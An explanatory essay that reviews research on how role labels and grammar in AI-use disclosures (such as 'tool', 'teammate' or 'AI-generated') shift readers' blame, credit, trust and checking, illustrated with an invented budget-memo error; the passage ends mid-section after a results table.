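# How the wording of AI disclosures changes blame, trust and checking

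## What a disclosure says and which judgments it can change

An AI disclosure is a statement telling readers, clients or reviewers that artificial intelligence was used in producing something. It can be a sentence at the foot of a report, a paragraph in a journal article or a tag on a picture. How to word one became a common question as language models spread. These systems write fluent prose on request and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

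Some AI disclosures use role labels, which are nouns that describe the AI's place in the work, such as "tool", "assistant", "teammate", "employee" or "coauthor". Others use content labels, which are short tags on the output, such as "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". Publishers and platforms ask for different words, so two people who used the same system in the same way may describe it quite differently. The question here is whether those differences in wording change what readers think or do.

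### A budget memo with a wrong figure

An analyst in a city's parks department has to write the annual budget memo. She gives a language model last year's accounts and asks for a draft. The draft puts next year's maintenance bill at $1.2 million, where the accounts point to $2.1 million. She rewrites the opening, skims the rest and sends the memo to the city council, which sets aside too little money. At the foot of the memo is one of these lines:

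- "Drafted with an AI tool"
- "Drafted by my AI assistant"
- "Written with an AI coauthor"
- "AI-generated"

The analyst is the discloser, the person who makes the disclosure and presents the work as her own. The company that built the model is its maker. The events are the same whichever of the four lines she uses.

The lines differ in grammar as well as in their nouns. "Drafted with an AI tool" describes the analyst as the drafter and the AI as her means (instrument wording). "Drafted by my AI assistant" describes the AI as the drafter (agentive wording). The grammar of "written with an AI coauthor" still leaves room for a human writer, but the word "coauthor" makes the AI something like her equal. "AI-generated" mentions no person. So if council members reacted differently to the "tool" line and the "assistant" line, that alone wouldn't show whether the noun or the grammar caused the difference.

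### What a council member might conclude

A council member who reads the memo, and perhaps later learns of the mistake, can form at least six judgments:

- who caused the error
- who is to blame for it
- who deserves credit for whatever is good in the memo
- whether the analyst is trustworthy
- whether the content is true
- how hard to check it

Disclosing AI use can affect blame, credit, trust and checking differently, so whether it helps or hurts the analyst is not a single question. A council member can believe that the model produced the wrong number and still put all the blame on the analyst. She can admire the analyst's candor but trust the figures less because of the disclosure. Credit and blame can also change by different amounts. Calling the AI a "coauthor" might halve the analyst's praise for a good memo without reducing the criticism for a bad one. The effect on checking is the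 hardest to predict. Doubt about AI could lead a reader to check the figures against the accounts, or to put the memo aside and check nothing, while a reader who liked the analyst's openness might check less carefully.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes blame from judgments about events ("it's bad that the parks are short of money") and about actions ("it's wrong to send figures nobody has checked"). Blame is directed at a person or other agent, and it needs a warrant. People can call something wrong without being able to explain why, but when they blame someone, others expect grounds, such as what the person did, knew or could have avoided. A disclosure can supply such grounds. A council member, for example, can say "She didn't even write it herself" only if somebody has disclosed it.

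The word "responsible" is easy to misinterpret here. Malle and colleagues left it out of their theory because researchers had used it to mean causing an event, having a duty, acting intentionally and deserving blame. A council member who rates the analyst "80 percent responsible" could mean any of these, and studies of AI that ask about responsibility have the same ambiguity.

### Wording effects and information effects

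Suppose council members blame the analyst less when the disclosure reads "AI-generated" than when it reads "drafted with an AI tool". If they pictured the same events in both cases, this is a wording effect, a change in judgment when only the words differ and the described facts are the same. But they may have pictured different events, since "AI-generated" suggests that the model produced everything, including the figures, whereas "an AI tool" could be little more than a spelling checker. If they judged the analyst differently for that reason, this is an information effect, because they were responding to what they took to be a fact about the AI's part in the work.

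*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) describes AI-assisted writing by whether the writer could have produced the text without AI, how much effort she put in, how deliberately she steered the model and how much of its output went straight into the final version. The memo's writer could probably have produced it without AI. She probably put in little effort, steered the model somewhat deliberately and used most of its output unchanged. No council member could learn all of that from any of the four lines.

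Even wordings that are true in exactly the same circumstances can leave a listener with different information. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, but, as Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, pointed out, speakers do not choose between the two descriptions at random. Their choice depends on what they know and think, so a listener can learn something from it. The argument takes one step of probability. Let C be a background fact that matters to the listener. If speakers pick wording A more often when C is true than when it is false, then hearing A rather than the alternative B should raise the listener's estimate of C:

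P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C) implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all analysts who use AI let it write the figures, and 60 percent of those analysts choose the line "AI-generated", compared with 20 percent of the others. A council member who sees "AI-generated" should then put the chance that the AI wrote the figures at 75 percent. If she sees any other line, she should put it at 33 percent. Her estimate reasonably depends on the wording, because analysts who used AI differently tend to choose different lines. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) likewise treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

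For experimenters it is a nuisance. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, used the case of a survey that describes a foreign country either as "a democracy" or as "not a democracy", in order to learn whether people are less willing to attack democracies. Respondents who read "a democracy" may also picture a country in Europe, and their reluctance may come from that. The comparison works only under what the three call information equivalence. Write Z for the version a respondent reads and B for her beliefs about everything in the background. Then the requirement, for every respondent i, is

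Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0).

If it fails, the difference between the groups may be unrelated to the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Dafoe and colleagues found any awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed in political science.

Most studies of AI labels change the label without describing what the AI did, because real labels usually leave this out. Readers fill the gap differently under each label, so the measured change combines the effect of the wording with the effect of what readers infer about the AI's work, in unknown proportions. Researchers can get closer to the wording effect by giving every reader the same account of what the AI did. They can also ask readers afterwards what they believe the AI did and check whether the answers differ by label. A more elaborate remedy, adapted from a design that Dafoe and colleagues proposed,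 would be to tell readers that the city's software picks the disclosure line at random, so the choice reveals nothing about the analyst. Studies that leave the AI's work undescribed still show how people react to a bare label, which is what most people see, but they are poor evidence that the wording alone caused the reaction.

### From a wrong figure to blame

Malle and colleagues call their account the path model because it describes the steps people take from a bad event to a judgment of blame. First, someone notices that a norm has been broken, here the norm that budget figures should be right. The council member then looks for an agent who caused the breach. If a flood had destroyed the accounts, she might be upset, but she would have nobody to blame.

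Once the council member has found an agent, she considers whether that agent acted intentionally. If the analyst understated the bill on purpose, the council member weighs the analyst's reasons, and blame depends on how well they justify what the analyst did. If it was a slip, the council member instead considers whether the analyst had an obligation to prevent the error and whether she had the capacity to, meaning that she could have foreseen it and stopped it.

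The analyst is open to blame on this route. She unintentionally caused the council's mistake by sending the memo, but accurate figures are part of her job, and she had the accounts on her desk. If the accounts had been in a system she could not open, she would have had less capacity to prevent the mistake and would get less blame.

The AI is a harder case. It produced the number, so it is among the causes, but Malle and colleagues set two further conditions for blame: the norm must apply to it by virtue of its role or identity, and it must be able to understand norms and adjust its behavior to them. It is debatable whether a language model meets these conditions, so a role label could matter here. Wording can settle part of a blame judgment in advance. When people hear that a man forgot his wife's birthday, "forgot" tells them he did not do it on purpose, and "wife" tells them he ought to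 have remembered. "Coauthor" could likewise imply that the AI has obligations, since authors normally answer for what they publish, whereas people don't think of a tool as having any.

The maker was less directly involved. It may have had a duty to test the model on tables of figures or to warn customers, and it was surely able to do both. But none of the four lines mentions the maker, so a council member has to think of it unprompted.

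The path model also gives a reason why disclosure might backfire. Writing "AI-generated" shows that the analyst knew where the text came from. If she also knew that language models get figures wrong, she could have foreseen the error, and knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take care. The disclosure could therefore make the AI look like more of a cause and the analyst look more negligent. The theory does not predict which effect is stronger.

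Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since applied the model directly to AI. They turned its steps into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the user and the deployer (the company that offers the AI system to the public), and compared the answers with the shares of legal fault that people assigned. Legal fault is narrower than blame. Under American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, an AI system cannot bear fault because it is not a legal person, but readers can still blame it.

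Not everyone accepts the order of the steps. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues instead that people first evaluate a harmful event spontaneously, and that a negative evaluation inclines them to interpret the evidence in favor of blame. A council member who dislikes AI might react badly to "AI-generated" and only then decide that the analyst had plenty of time to check. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* (Spellman) argues that judgments of blame and cause may shape each other over several rounds. The steps are still a useful checklist on either view, as long as we don't treat a reader's stated reasons as proof of how she reached her judgment.

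### Seeing a mind in the software

Whether people see an AI as something they can blame depends partly on mind perception, the extent to which they credit it with a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had visitors to a website compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, God and the visitors themselves, on capacities such as feeling pain or making plans. The ratings fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and other capacities to feel. Agency includes self-control, memory, planning, communication, thought and a sense of right and wrong.

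Gray and colleagues tied agency to responsibility for one's acts, and experience to having rights and being capable of being wronged. Agency matters more for the memo, because a council member who thinks of the AI as something that plans and remembers is closer to thinking that it could have caught the mistake, even if she doesn't believe it feels anything. Agentive wording is a feature of grammar, and whether it leads readers to believe that the AI has agency in this sense needs to be tested.

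### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments. A vignette is a short description of an imagined situation, like the story of the memo. Researchers write two or more versions, randomly assign each person to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment means the groups should be alike apart from the version they read. Differences in their answers reflect the version, plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, explains.

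In a hypothetical study, 400 people read about the memo, half with the "tool" line and half with the "coauthor" line, and then rate the analyst's blame from 0 to 100. The "tool" group averages 70 and the "coauthor" group 62, so changing the line from "tool" to "coauthor" lowers blame by 8 points on average. That could mean that everyone would blame her 8 points less, or that half would blame her 16 points less and the rest would blame her just as much.

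A subgroup effect is the effect within one kind of reader. Say half of the 400 use AI every week. Among them the "coauthor" line lowers blame by 15 points, from 70 to 55, and among the others by 1 point, from 70 to 69. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 14 points. As an equation, with "coauthor" and "user" each standing for 1 if true and 0 if not:

blame = 70 − 1 × coauthor + 0 × user − 14 × (coauthor × user).

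The last term is the interaction, a difference in an effect between subgroups. Researchers often don't test for it and instead report that an effect was statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be chance alone, in one subgroup and not in the other. The two effects may still be too close to tell apart, so the textbook chapter *Heterogeneity and Generalization* recommends testing the difference itself. As a rule of thumb, *Causal quartets* (2023) says that detecting an interaction can take 16 times as many people as detecting a main effect, the effect of one factor averaged over the others. This figure assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect and its estimate twice as noisy, since the required sample grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect size. Many published subgroup differences have turned out to be false or exaggerated, according to the review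 *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, so it is better to wait for more evidence before relying on a surprising one from a small study.

An interaction can also involve two things that the researchers vary. In the memo, they could vary the noun and the grammar by writing four disclosures: "drafted with an AI tool", "drafted by an AI tool", "drafted with an AI assistant" and "drafted by an AI assistant". Comparing them would separate the effect of the noun, the effect of the grammar and any extra effect of combining "by" with "assistant".

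Vignettes work well for studying blame, credit and trust, because people can simply report those judgments. They are much weaker for studying checking, because people who say they would go through the figures carefully may not do it. To study checking, researchers have to give people a memo with planted mistakes and count how many each person finds, which is called error detection.

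## How grammar and role names make an AI seem like an agent

Psychologists have mostly studied grammar and role labels separately. The work on grammar is older and began with studies of accidents that didn't involve computers.

### Who toppled the candle

A transitive verb takes an object, as in "she toppled the candle". Readers tend to see the subject of such a verb as the doer, and also to assume that it acted willingly, can perceive and feel, and made the thing happen. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) credits this analysis to the linguist David Dowty. Many English verbs also work without an object, so "the candle toppled" can describe the same accident without mentioning the doer.

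In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version, she "flopped her napkin" onto a candle, toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. In the other version, the napkin flopped, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage ($935 against $689). Both differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect.

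Fausey and Boroditsky ran a second study, with 179 students, to test whether students in the first had charged Mrs. Smith more only because they blamed her more. This time the students were also given an independent panel's verdict, which put her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. They charged her $426 on average after the mildest verdict and $974 after the harshest, but the verbs still made a difference of $153, whatever the panel had decided.

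The third study used an event that nearly everyone knew. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. The 589 participants read either that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore. Some also watched the last six seconds of the performance, before or after reading. They then divided 100 percent of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Participants gave Timberlake 39 percent after the agentive text and 30 percent after the other, and the share given to chance was lower after the agentive text by about the same amount. Jackson's share did not change. Fewer than half the participants fined Timberlake anything, perhaps because they were told that a court had dismissed the real fine, but the average fine was $88,818 after the agentive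 text and $57,989 after the other. The effect was about the same with the video as without it.

The video matters because the wording of the restaurant story may have changed what readers thought happened. "She toppled the candle" may suggest that her hand knocked it over, while "the candle toppled" leaves more room for bad luck. That would be an information effect, a possibility Fausey and Boroditsky themselves raise, citing Sher and McKenzie. They had also found a link between wording and verdicts in the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Cases with the phrase "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for cases with "it broke", but people may simply have said "broke it" more often when the defendant was guilty. Those who watched the Super Bowl clip had all seen the same event, so they had less to learn from the verbs.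 They could still have inferred something from the wording about what Timberlake intended, because six seconds of dancing do not make that clear.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two studies with the original materials, in English with American adults and in Croatian with students. The results replicated in English. Posavec (2023) continued this work in a Zagreb master's thesis, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, and put the effects in the first study at 0.58 standard deviations for blame and 0.47 for money. Tonković and her colleagues also asked how active a part Mrs. Smith had played in the fire, and agentive verbs raised that rating too. This question is the closest this line of research comes to measuring perceived agency itself.

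In Croatian, the effect on blame shrank to 0.18 standard deviations, and the effect on money disappeared. In the second Croatian study, the verbs did not even make Mrs. Smith seem more active. Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and tested them on 462 young adults. The verbs changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. The effect is therefore well established in English for one restaurant fire, but it is uncertain whether it extends to other accidents and languages.

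The Mrs. Smith result is also hard to extend to AI disclosures. Every reader already knows that she can act, and the verbs only affected how far she seemed to have acted on this occasion, whereas it is in doubt whether an AI can act at all. Fausey and Boroditsky also left out the passive voice, but most disclosure lines are shortened passives such as "drafted by" or "written with". Their finding applies more directly to how someone later reports the mistake in the parks memo, such as "the analyst understated the bill" or "the bill came out too low".

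### Making a machine the subject

English speakers can make a thing the subject of a sentence, as if it were performing the action. They can write that doctors saved lives by using a scanner, or that the scanner saved lives by helping doctors. AI developers often choose the second pattern. For example, Google wrote in a blog post that its Gemini model could "understand, explain and generate high-quality code".

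The evidence that such sentences make a machine seem more like an agent is mixed. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reviews two experiments by Kopp and colleagues on descriptions of an industrial robot. In one description, "Paul" waits patiently during the employees' lunch break, while in the other, "UR-5" is in idle mode. Factory workers found the robot more humanlike when they read about Paul, but technology students did not. The students may have known too much about robots for the wording to affect them, though the two experiments also differed in method. The workers' reaction also can't be attributed to grammar alone, because the Paul description gave the robot a human name. The paper's own experiment, on blame for an AI's bad medical advice, also found that the effect of wording depended on readers' experience with AI.

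Tests of product descriptions and news articles have given less support for a large effect. According to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Inie and colleagues (2024) and Dorsch and Deroy (2025) found that human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to people's judgments of AI products. Both studies left open whether the effect depends on the technology, the wording and the kind of judgment, so Hou and her colleagues tested two technologies and a wider range of opinions.

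The researchers took published articles about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on Netflix or Amazon, and edited each into a human-like version and a plain version. In the human-like version of one passage, recommendation systems are "smart engines" that make predictions, while in the plain version companies use algorithms to make them, which is very close to the contrast between agentive and instrument wording. Each participant read seven or eight pages and had to pass a comprehension test. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

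Among the 718 people who read one of these versions, the choice of language made no substantial difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The result is therefore evidence that any immediate effect is small, which a non-significant result alone would not be. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Their opinions shifted, and they then described a chatbot in more human terms. So people's opinions about AI can change in a single sitting, but human-like phrasing in an otherwise neutral article did not change them substantially.

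However, Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI, which reflect perceived agency only indirectly. A reader might finish with a stronger sense that a language model "thinks" and still hold the same view of safety testing. If that happened here, the impression had few immediate consequences. The texts were also about AI in general, on which many people have settled views, whereas the restaurant story described one accident that readers had never heard of. Wording probably has more influence when people have little else on which to base a judgment.

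### Programs, tools and companions

The noun can matter even when it names only a kind of software. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied what they called systems that make or support decisions. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected laypeople's impressions of the system, such as how complex it seemed. The researchers were partly concerned that two research teams could get different results for the same system if one calls it "an algorithm" and the other "an AI".

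*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) later extended the comparison to newer terms. In its two preregistered studies, people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". But an algorithm and a chatbot may well be different products, so the studies don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the information it gives about the product. They also don't show that any of the terms makes software seem more like an agent.

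In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed American adults without computer science training one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

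Only the companion video made a difference. Its viewers rated the 40 capacities at an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Ratings were higher for capacities for thought (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded them. It also appeared in a second study with 604 people nine months later.

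People who watched the machine or tool videos attributed about as much mind to language models as people who watched no video. This suggests that people already think of a language model as something like a tool, so calling it one tells them little they didn't already believe. An analyst who writes "AI tool" may avoid raising the AI's perceived agency, but these results don't show that the phrase would lower it.

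Seeing more of a mind in the AI did not mean trusting it more. In the first study, people who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). In the second, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta and agreed with it about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. Using Theta also seems to have weakened the companion video's effect. Among people who watched that video, those who used Theta before rating the capacities for thought gave 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first.

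The five-minute video described language models as having agency and intentions, so viewers who then credited them with intentions may just have believed what they heard. It was also a much stronger intervention than one noun in a disclosure. Studies of the word "teammate" are a closer test of what a role label does.

### When the newcomer is a "teammate"

Technology companies have begun to market AI systems as teammates. In *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson asked whether this word makes people see more of a mind in the AI, and whether that makes them more willing to accept it. They used the two dimensions of mind perception that Gray and colleagues had described, agency and experience. To measure acceptance, they asked how useful the AI seemed, how easy it would be to deal with and whether people intended to deal with it. They also measured cognitive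 trust, the belief that the AI is reliable and competent, and affective trust, the feeling that it cares.

The first study was a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each thought of one AI system and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw the AI more as a teammate credited it with more agency and experience than those who saw it more as a tool. Those who perceived more agency also found the AI more useful, easier to use and more reliable, and those who perceived more experience felt more affective trust. But the researchers didn't assign the labels, so employees may have called the AI a teammate because they already saw a mind in it, or because they used a more capable system.

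In the second study, the researchers therefore assigned the label at random. They asked 485 students to imagine that a newcomer, either a human or an AI, was joining their team as a "teammate" or as "support". The researchers avoided "tool" here because people don't normally use the word for a human colleague.

Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.33-point difference ran from −0.01 to 0.67, so the data are just compatible with no effect. The label made no detectable difference to the perceived agency of human newcomers, but the difference between its effects on AI and human newcomers also fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Ratings of the AI's experience were 2.73 and 2.56, which did not differ detectably. Harris-Watson and her colleagues conclude that the teammate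 label increased perceived agency, but I think this study alone supports only the conclusion that it probably did.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of their own experiments and found that thinking of an AI as sentient changed people's reactions more, on average, than thinking of it as autonomous. A label that affects only how much agency people see in an AI may therefore leave the stronger influence, perceived sentience, unchanged.

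In the third study, Harris-Watson and colleagues used a sharper contrast. The 505 students read a story in which an AI, called either a "tool" or a "teammate", joined their team. This time, "teammate" significantly raised both the AI's perceived agency and its perceived experience, but did not make the students more accepting of the AI overall.

### Two effects in opposite directions

To see how that can happen, write "teammate" as 1 for students who read that word and 0 for those who read "tool". A simplified version of the analysis has two equations:

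agency = a₀ + a × teammate

usefulness = c₀ + c × teammate + b × agency

Here a is the amount by which the label raises perceived agency, and b is how much more useful the AI seems for each extra point of agency. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, the part of the label's influence that passes through agency. The direct effect, c, is the difference the label makes between students who perceive the same amount of agency. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total:

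total effect = c + a × b

The indirect effect on usefulness was 0.10 and the direct effect was −0.27, for a total of −0.17. Students who read "teammate" saw more agency in the AI, and students who saw more agency found it more useful. But at any given level of agency, the AI seemed less useful as a teammate than as a tool. The pattern was the same for the other two measures of acceptance.

| Measure of acceptance | Through agency | Direct | Sum |
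|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | 0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums are approximate, because the full model has another path through perceived experience.

If the indirect effect on usefulness had been 0.27, the total effect would have been zero, and a researcher who compared only the two groups' usefulness ratings would have concluded that the label did nothing. The actual total of −0.17 is also hard to distinguish from zero if it is about as uncertain as the direct effect, which had a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.11. In the simple correlations, the label had no significant relationship with two of the three measures of acceptance.

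The split between direct and indirect effects is uncertain, however, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not how much agency each student perceived. Students who like AI might rate it as both more capable of planning and more useful, without the first causing the second. In that case b is too large, and so is the indirect effect. The total effect doesn't change, since it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, so the estimated direct effect must be too negative by the same amount. For example, if the true indirect effect on usefulness were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the direct effect would be −0.22 and the total would still be −0.17. The experiment gives good evidence that "teammate" raised perceived agency and that it brought no overall gain in acceptance. It is much less certain how much the label helped through perceived agency and how much it hurt in other ways,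 and the negative direct effects did not appear consistently in the other two studies.

Harris-Watson suspects that the direct effect, if it is real, occurs because people feel threatened. She told Hoffa in *Teammate or tool?*, a Purdue University news article, that people usually react negatively to AI teammates because the idea makes them think about their job security and whether their employer still values them. The experiments did not measure these feelings. Such feelings are a plausible reason for employees to resist the word "teammate", but a weaker one for outsiders, such as a city council member whose job is not at risk from the parks department's software.

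### Working with the AI instead of reading about it

In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online, in real time, with a commercially available language model, which was presented to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. Those with a "teammate" trusted it significantly more, and the tone of their conversations with it was more positive. Their earlier experience with AI still predicted what they thought of it.

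The result is hard to reconcile with the students' lukewarm reaction and with a 2023 study led by Flathmann. Harris-Watson and colleagues report that the same word made people uncomfortable in that study. The setting may explain some of the difference. Someone who has just finished a task with a fluent and helpful model has evidence that it can behave like a teammate, while a student who reads a paragraph has only the word to go on. Flathmann and colleagues also measured trust in the AI among its own users. The council member who reads the analyst's memo never talks to the model, so she is closer to the students' position.

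In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) found that their descriptions of an AI did not change how people saw it. Participants imagined a working day in recruiting or in science with help from an AI tool, an AI teammate or a human assistant. Of the 217 people in the final sample, 150 read about an AI. On a five-point scale of how much the AI seemed like a teammate, the "teammate" group gave it an average of 2.68 and the "tool" group 2.56. On a scale from 1 for a pure tool to 100 for a pure teammate, the averages were 31 and 28. Neither difference was significant, even though the teammate version also described the AI as communicating and taking initiative. Most participants apparently already believed that AI is a tool and did not change their minds.

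Hoffmann and colleagues found no effect of the descriptions, then sorted people by how they saw the AI themselves. Those who saw it as more of a teammate reported a much stronger feeling of team cohesion. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation, 0.80, is so high that the two questionnaires may be measuring nearly the same thing. *Cracking the case together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations between people and an AI. Participants who perceived it as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion and talked with it more collaboratively. Like the employee survey, these comparisons concern what people already believe about an AI. An organization that treats them as a reason to introduce its software as a "teammate" is assuming that the label produces the belief, which it didn't do in Hoffmann's experiment.

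### How much perceived agency changes

No role label has yet been shown to have a large and dependable effect on how much agency people see in an AI. The best-supported claim about a single noun is that "teammate" raises perceived agency somewhat compared with "tool". This rests mainly on one experiment with 505 students, and Hoffmann's smaller study of a related impression found no clear difference. The result for "companion" has been replicated, but "companion" was the theme of a whole video, not a single label. The solid evidence on agentive grammar concerns a person who knocks over a candle, not an AI.

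The effects are easier to compare as percentages of each rating scale's range. Using "teammate" instead of "support" changed perceived agency by between 5 and 6 percent of the range, the companion video changed ratings of mental capacities by 6 percent, and Hoffmann's descriptions changed the impression of a teammate by 3 percent. This comparison is rough because the measures differ. In the study with both human and AI newcomers, humans scored 1.35 points higher than AIs on perceived agency, and the difference between "teammate" and "support" was about a quarter as large.

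The term "AI tool" therefore probably leaves the analyst's readers with the picture of AI they already had, while "AI teammate" might make them see AI as slightly more like an agent. The effect of "assistant" is less clear. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest it as a middle option similar to "support", but their experiments did not test "assistant", "employee" or "coauthor".

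## How wording divides blame between the AI, its user and its maker

If a disclosure makes an AI seem slightly more like an agent, readers may blame the AI for more of what goes wrong. It is less clear who they would then blame less. For the parks memo, it could be the analyst, the maker or nobody, because blame need not add up to a fixed total.

The way researchers ask about blame affects what they can find. If people rate each party on its own scale, all the ratings can rise together. If people rank the parties, or divide a sum of money between them, one party can gain only when another loses. A party's share of the blame can also fall even though people blame it as much as before. For example, if the analyst's rating stays at 60 while the AI's rises from 20 to 40, her share of the total drops from three-quarters to three-fifths.

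### The portrait at Christie's

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. An algorithm had generated the image after training on Renaissance paintings, and Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected it, printed it and put it on the market. Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently reused, with few changes, code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer. Christie's told the public that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind".

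In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide responsibility between an AI and the humans around it. Participants read about an AI artwork and four human parties: an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who chose the final image and took it to auction, a technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and a crowd whose work supplied the training images. Some participants read that the artwork sold at a prestigious auction house, and others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

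In the first experiment, the researchers described the AI the same way to everyone and compared people who already saw it as more humanlike with people who saw it as less so. The first group held the AI more responsible (4.75 against 3.03 on the rating scale). They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, but rated the artist about the same, so the artist's share of the responsibility was smaller. This is only a correlation. It could arise because some people tend to give high ratings, and would therefore rate the AI as more humanlike and nearly everyone as more responsible.

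The second experiment matters most because the researchers randomly assigned the description of the AI. One version described it as a tool used by a human artist, and the other as an artist that acted independently. Compared with readers of the first version, readers of the second held the AI more responsible (t = 2.59), the artist less responsible (t = −3.38) and the technologist more responsible (t = 3.16). A t value is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction seldom arise by chance. With roughly 320 participants, these differences are between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the effect of the verbs on how much Mrs. Smith was blamed for the restaurant fire.

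The paper reports a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's responsibility, which is too small for a t of 2.59. The correct value is about 0.01, or half that for a one-sided test. The finding doesn't depend on the misprint. In regressions that controlled for whether the artwork won praise or a fine, the p-values for the effect of the description were 0.007 for the AI, 0.005 for the technologist and 0.027 for the artist. This effect did not differ detectably between the good and the bad outcome.

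Participants also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the four human parties. After the agent version, they gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. These differences were around half a standard deviation or a little more, which is bigger than the differences in responsibility ratings. But the total was fixed and the AI could not receive any of it, so any share taken from the artist had to go to another human, which partly explains the technologist's larger share. The responsibility ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the technologist's higher rating is better evidence of the wording's effect.

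In both versions, the artist was the most accountable human, followed by the curator, the technologist and then the crowd. The agent version narrowed the gap between the artist and the technologist.

The experiment's two versions differed in more than wording. The agent version described the AI in humanlike language and also had it do more by itself, and Epstein and colleagues ask whether the behavior, the language or both produced the result. Readers who learn that an AI worked independently also learn that the artist did less, so at least some of the shift probably came from that information rather than from the wording.

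### "Dr. A.I." and its bad advice

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, by Petersen and Almor, tests grammar more closely. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina to read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model from the company Health A.I. In the story, several people followed its advice on treating a cold and ended up in the hospital, and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, a recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." The agentive version also described the AI as trying to help based on "what it knew", while the instrument version mentioned "the company's data".

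The students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. After the researchers excluded those who had not finished or could not recall the story, 122 remained. Petersen and Almor had predicted that agentive wording would raise the AI's responsibility and lower the company's. These were the average ratings:

| Party | Agentive version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
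| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

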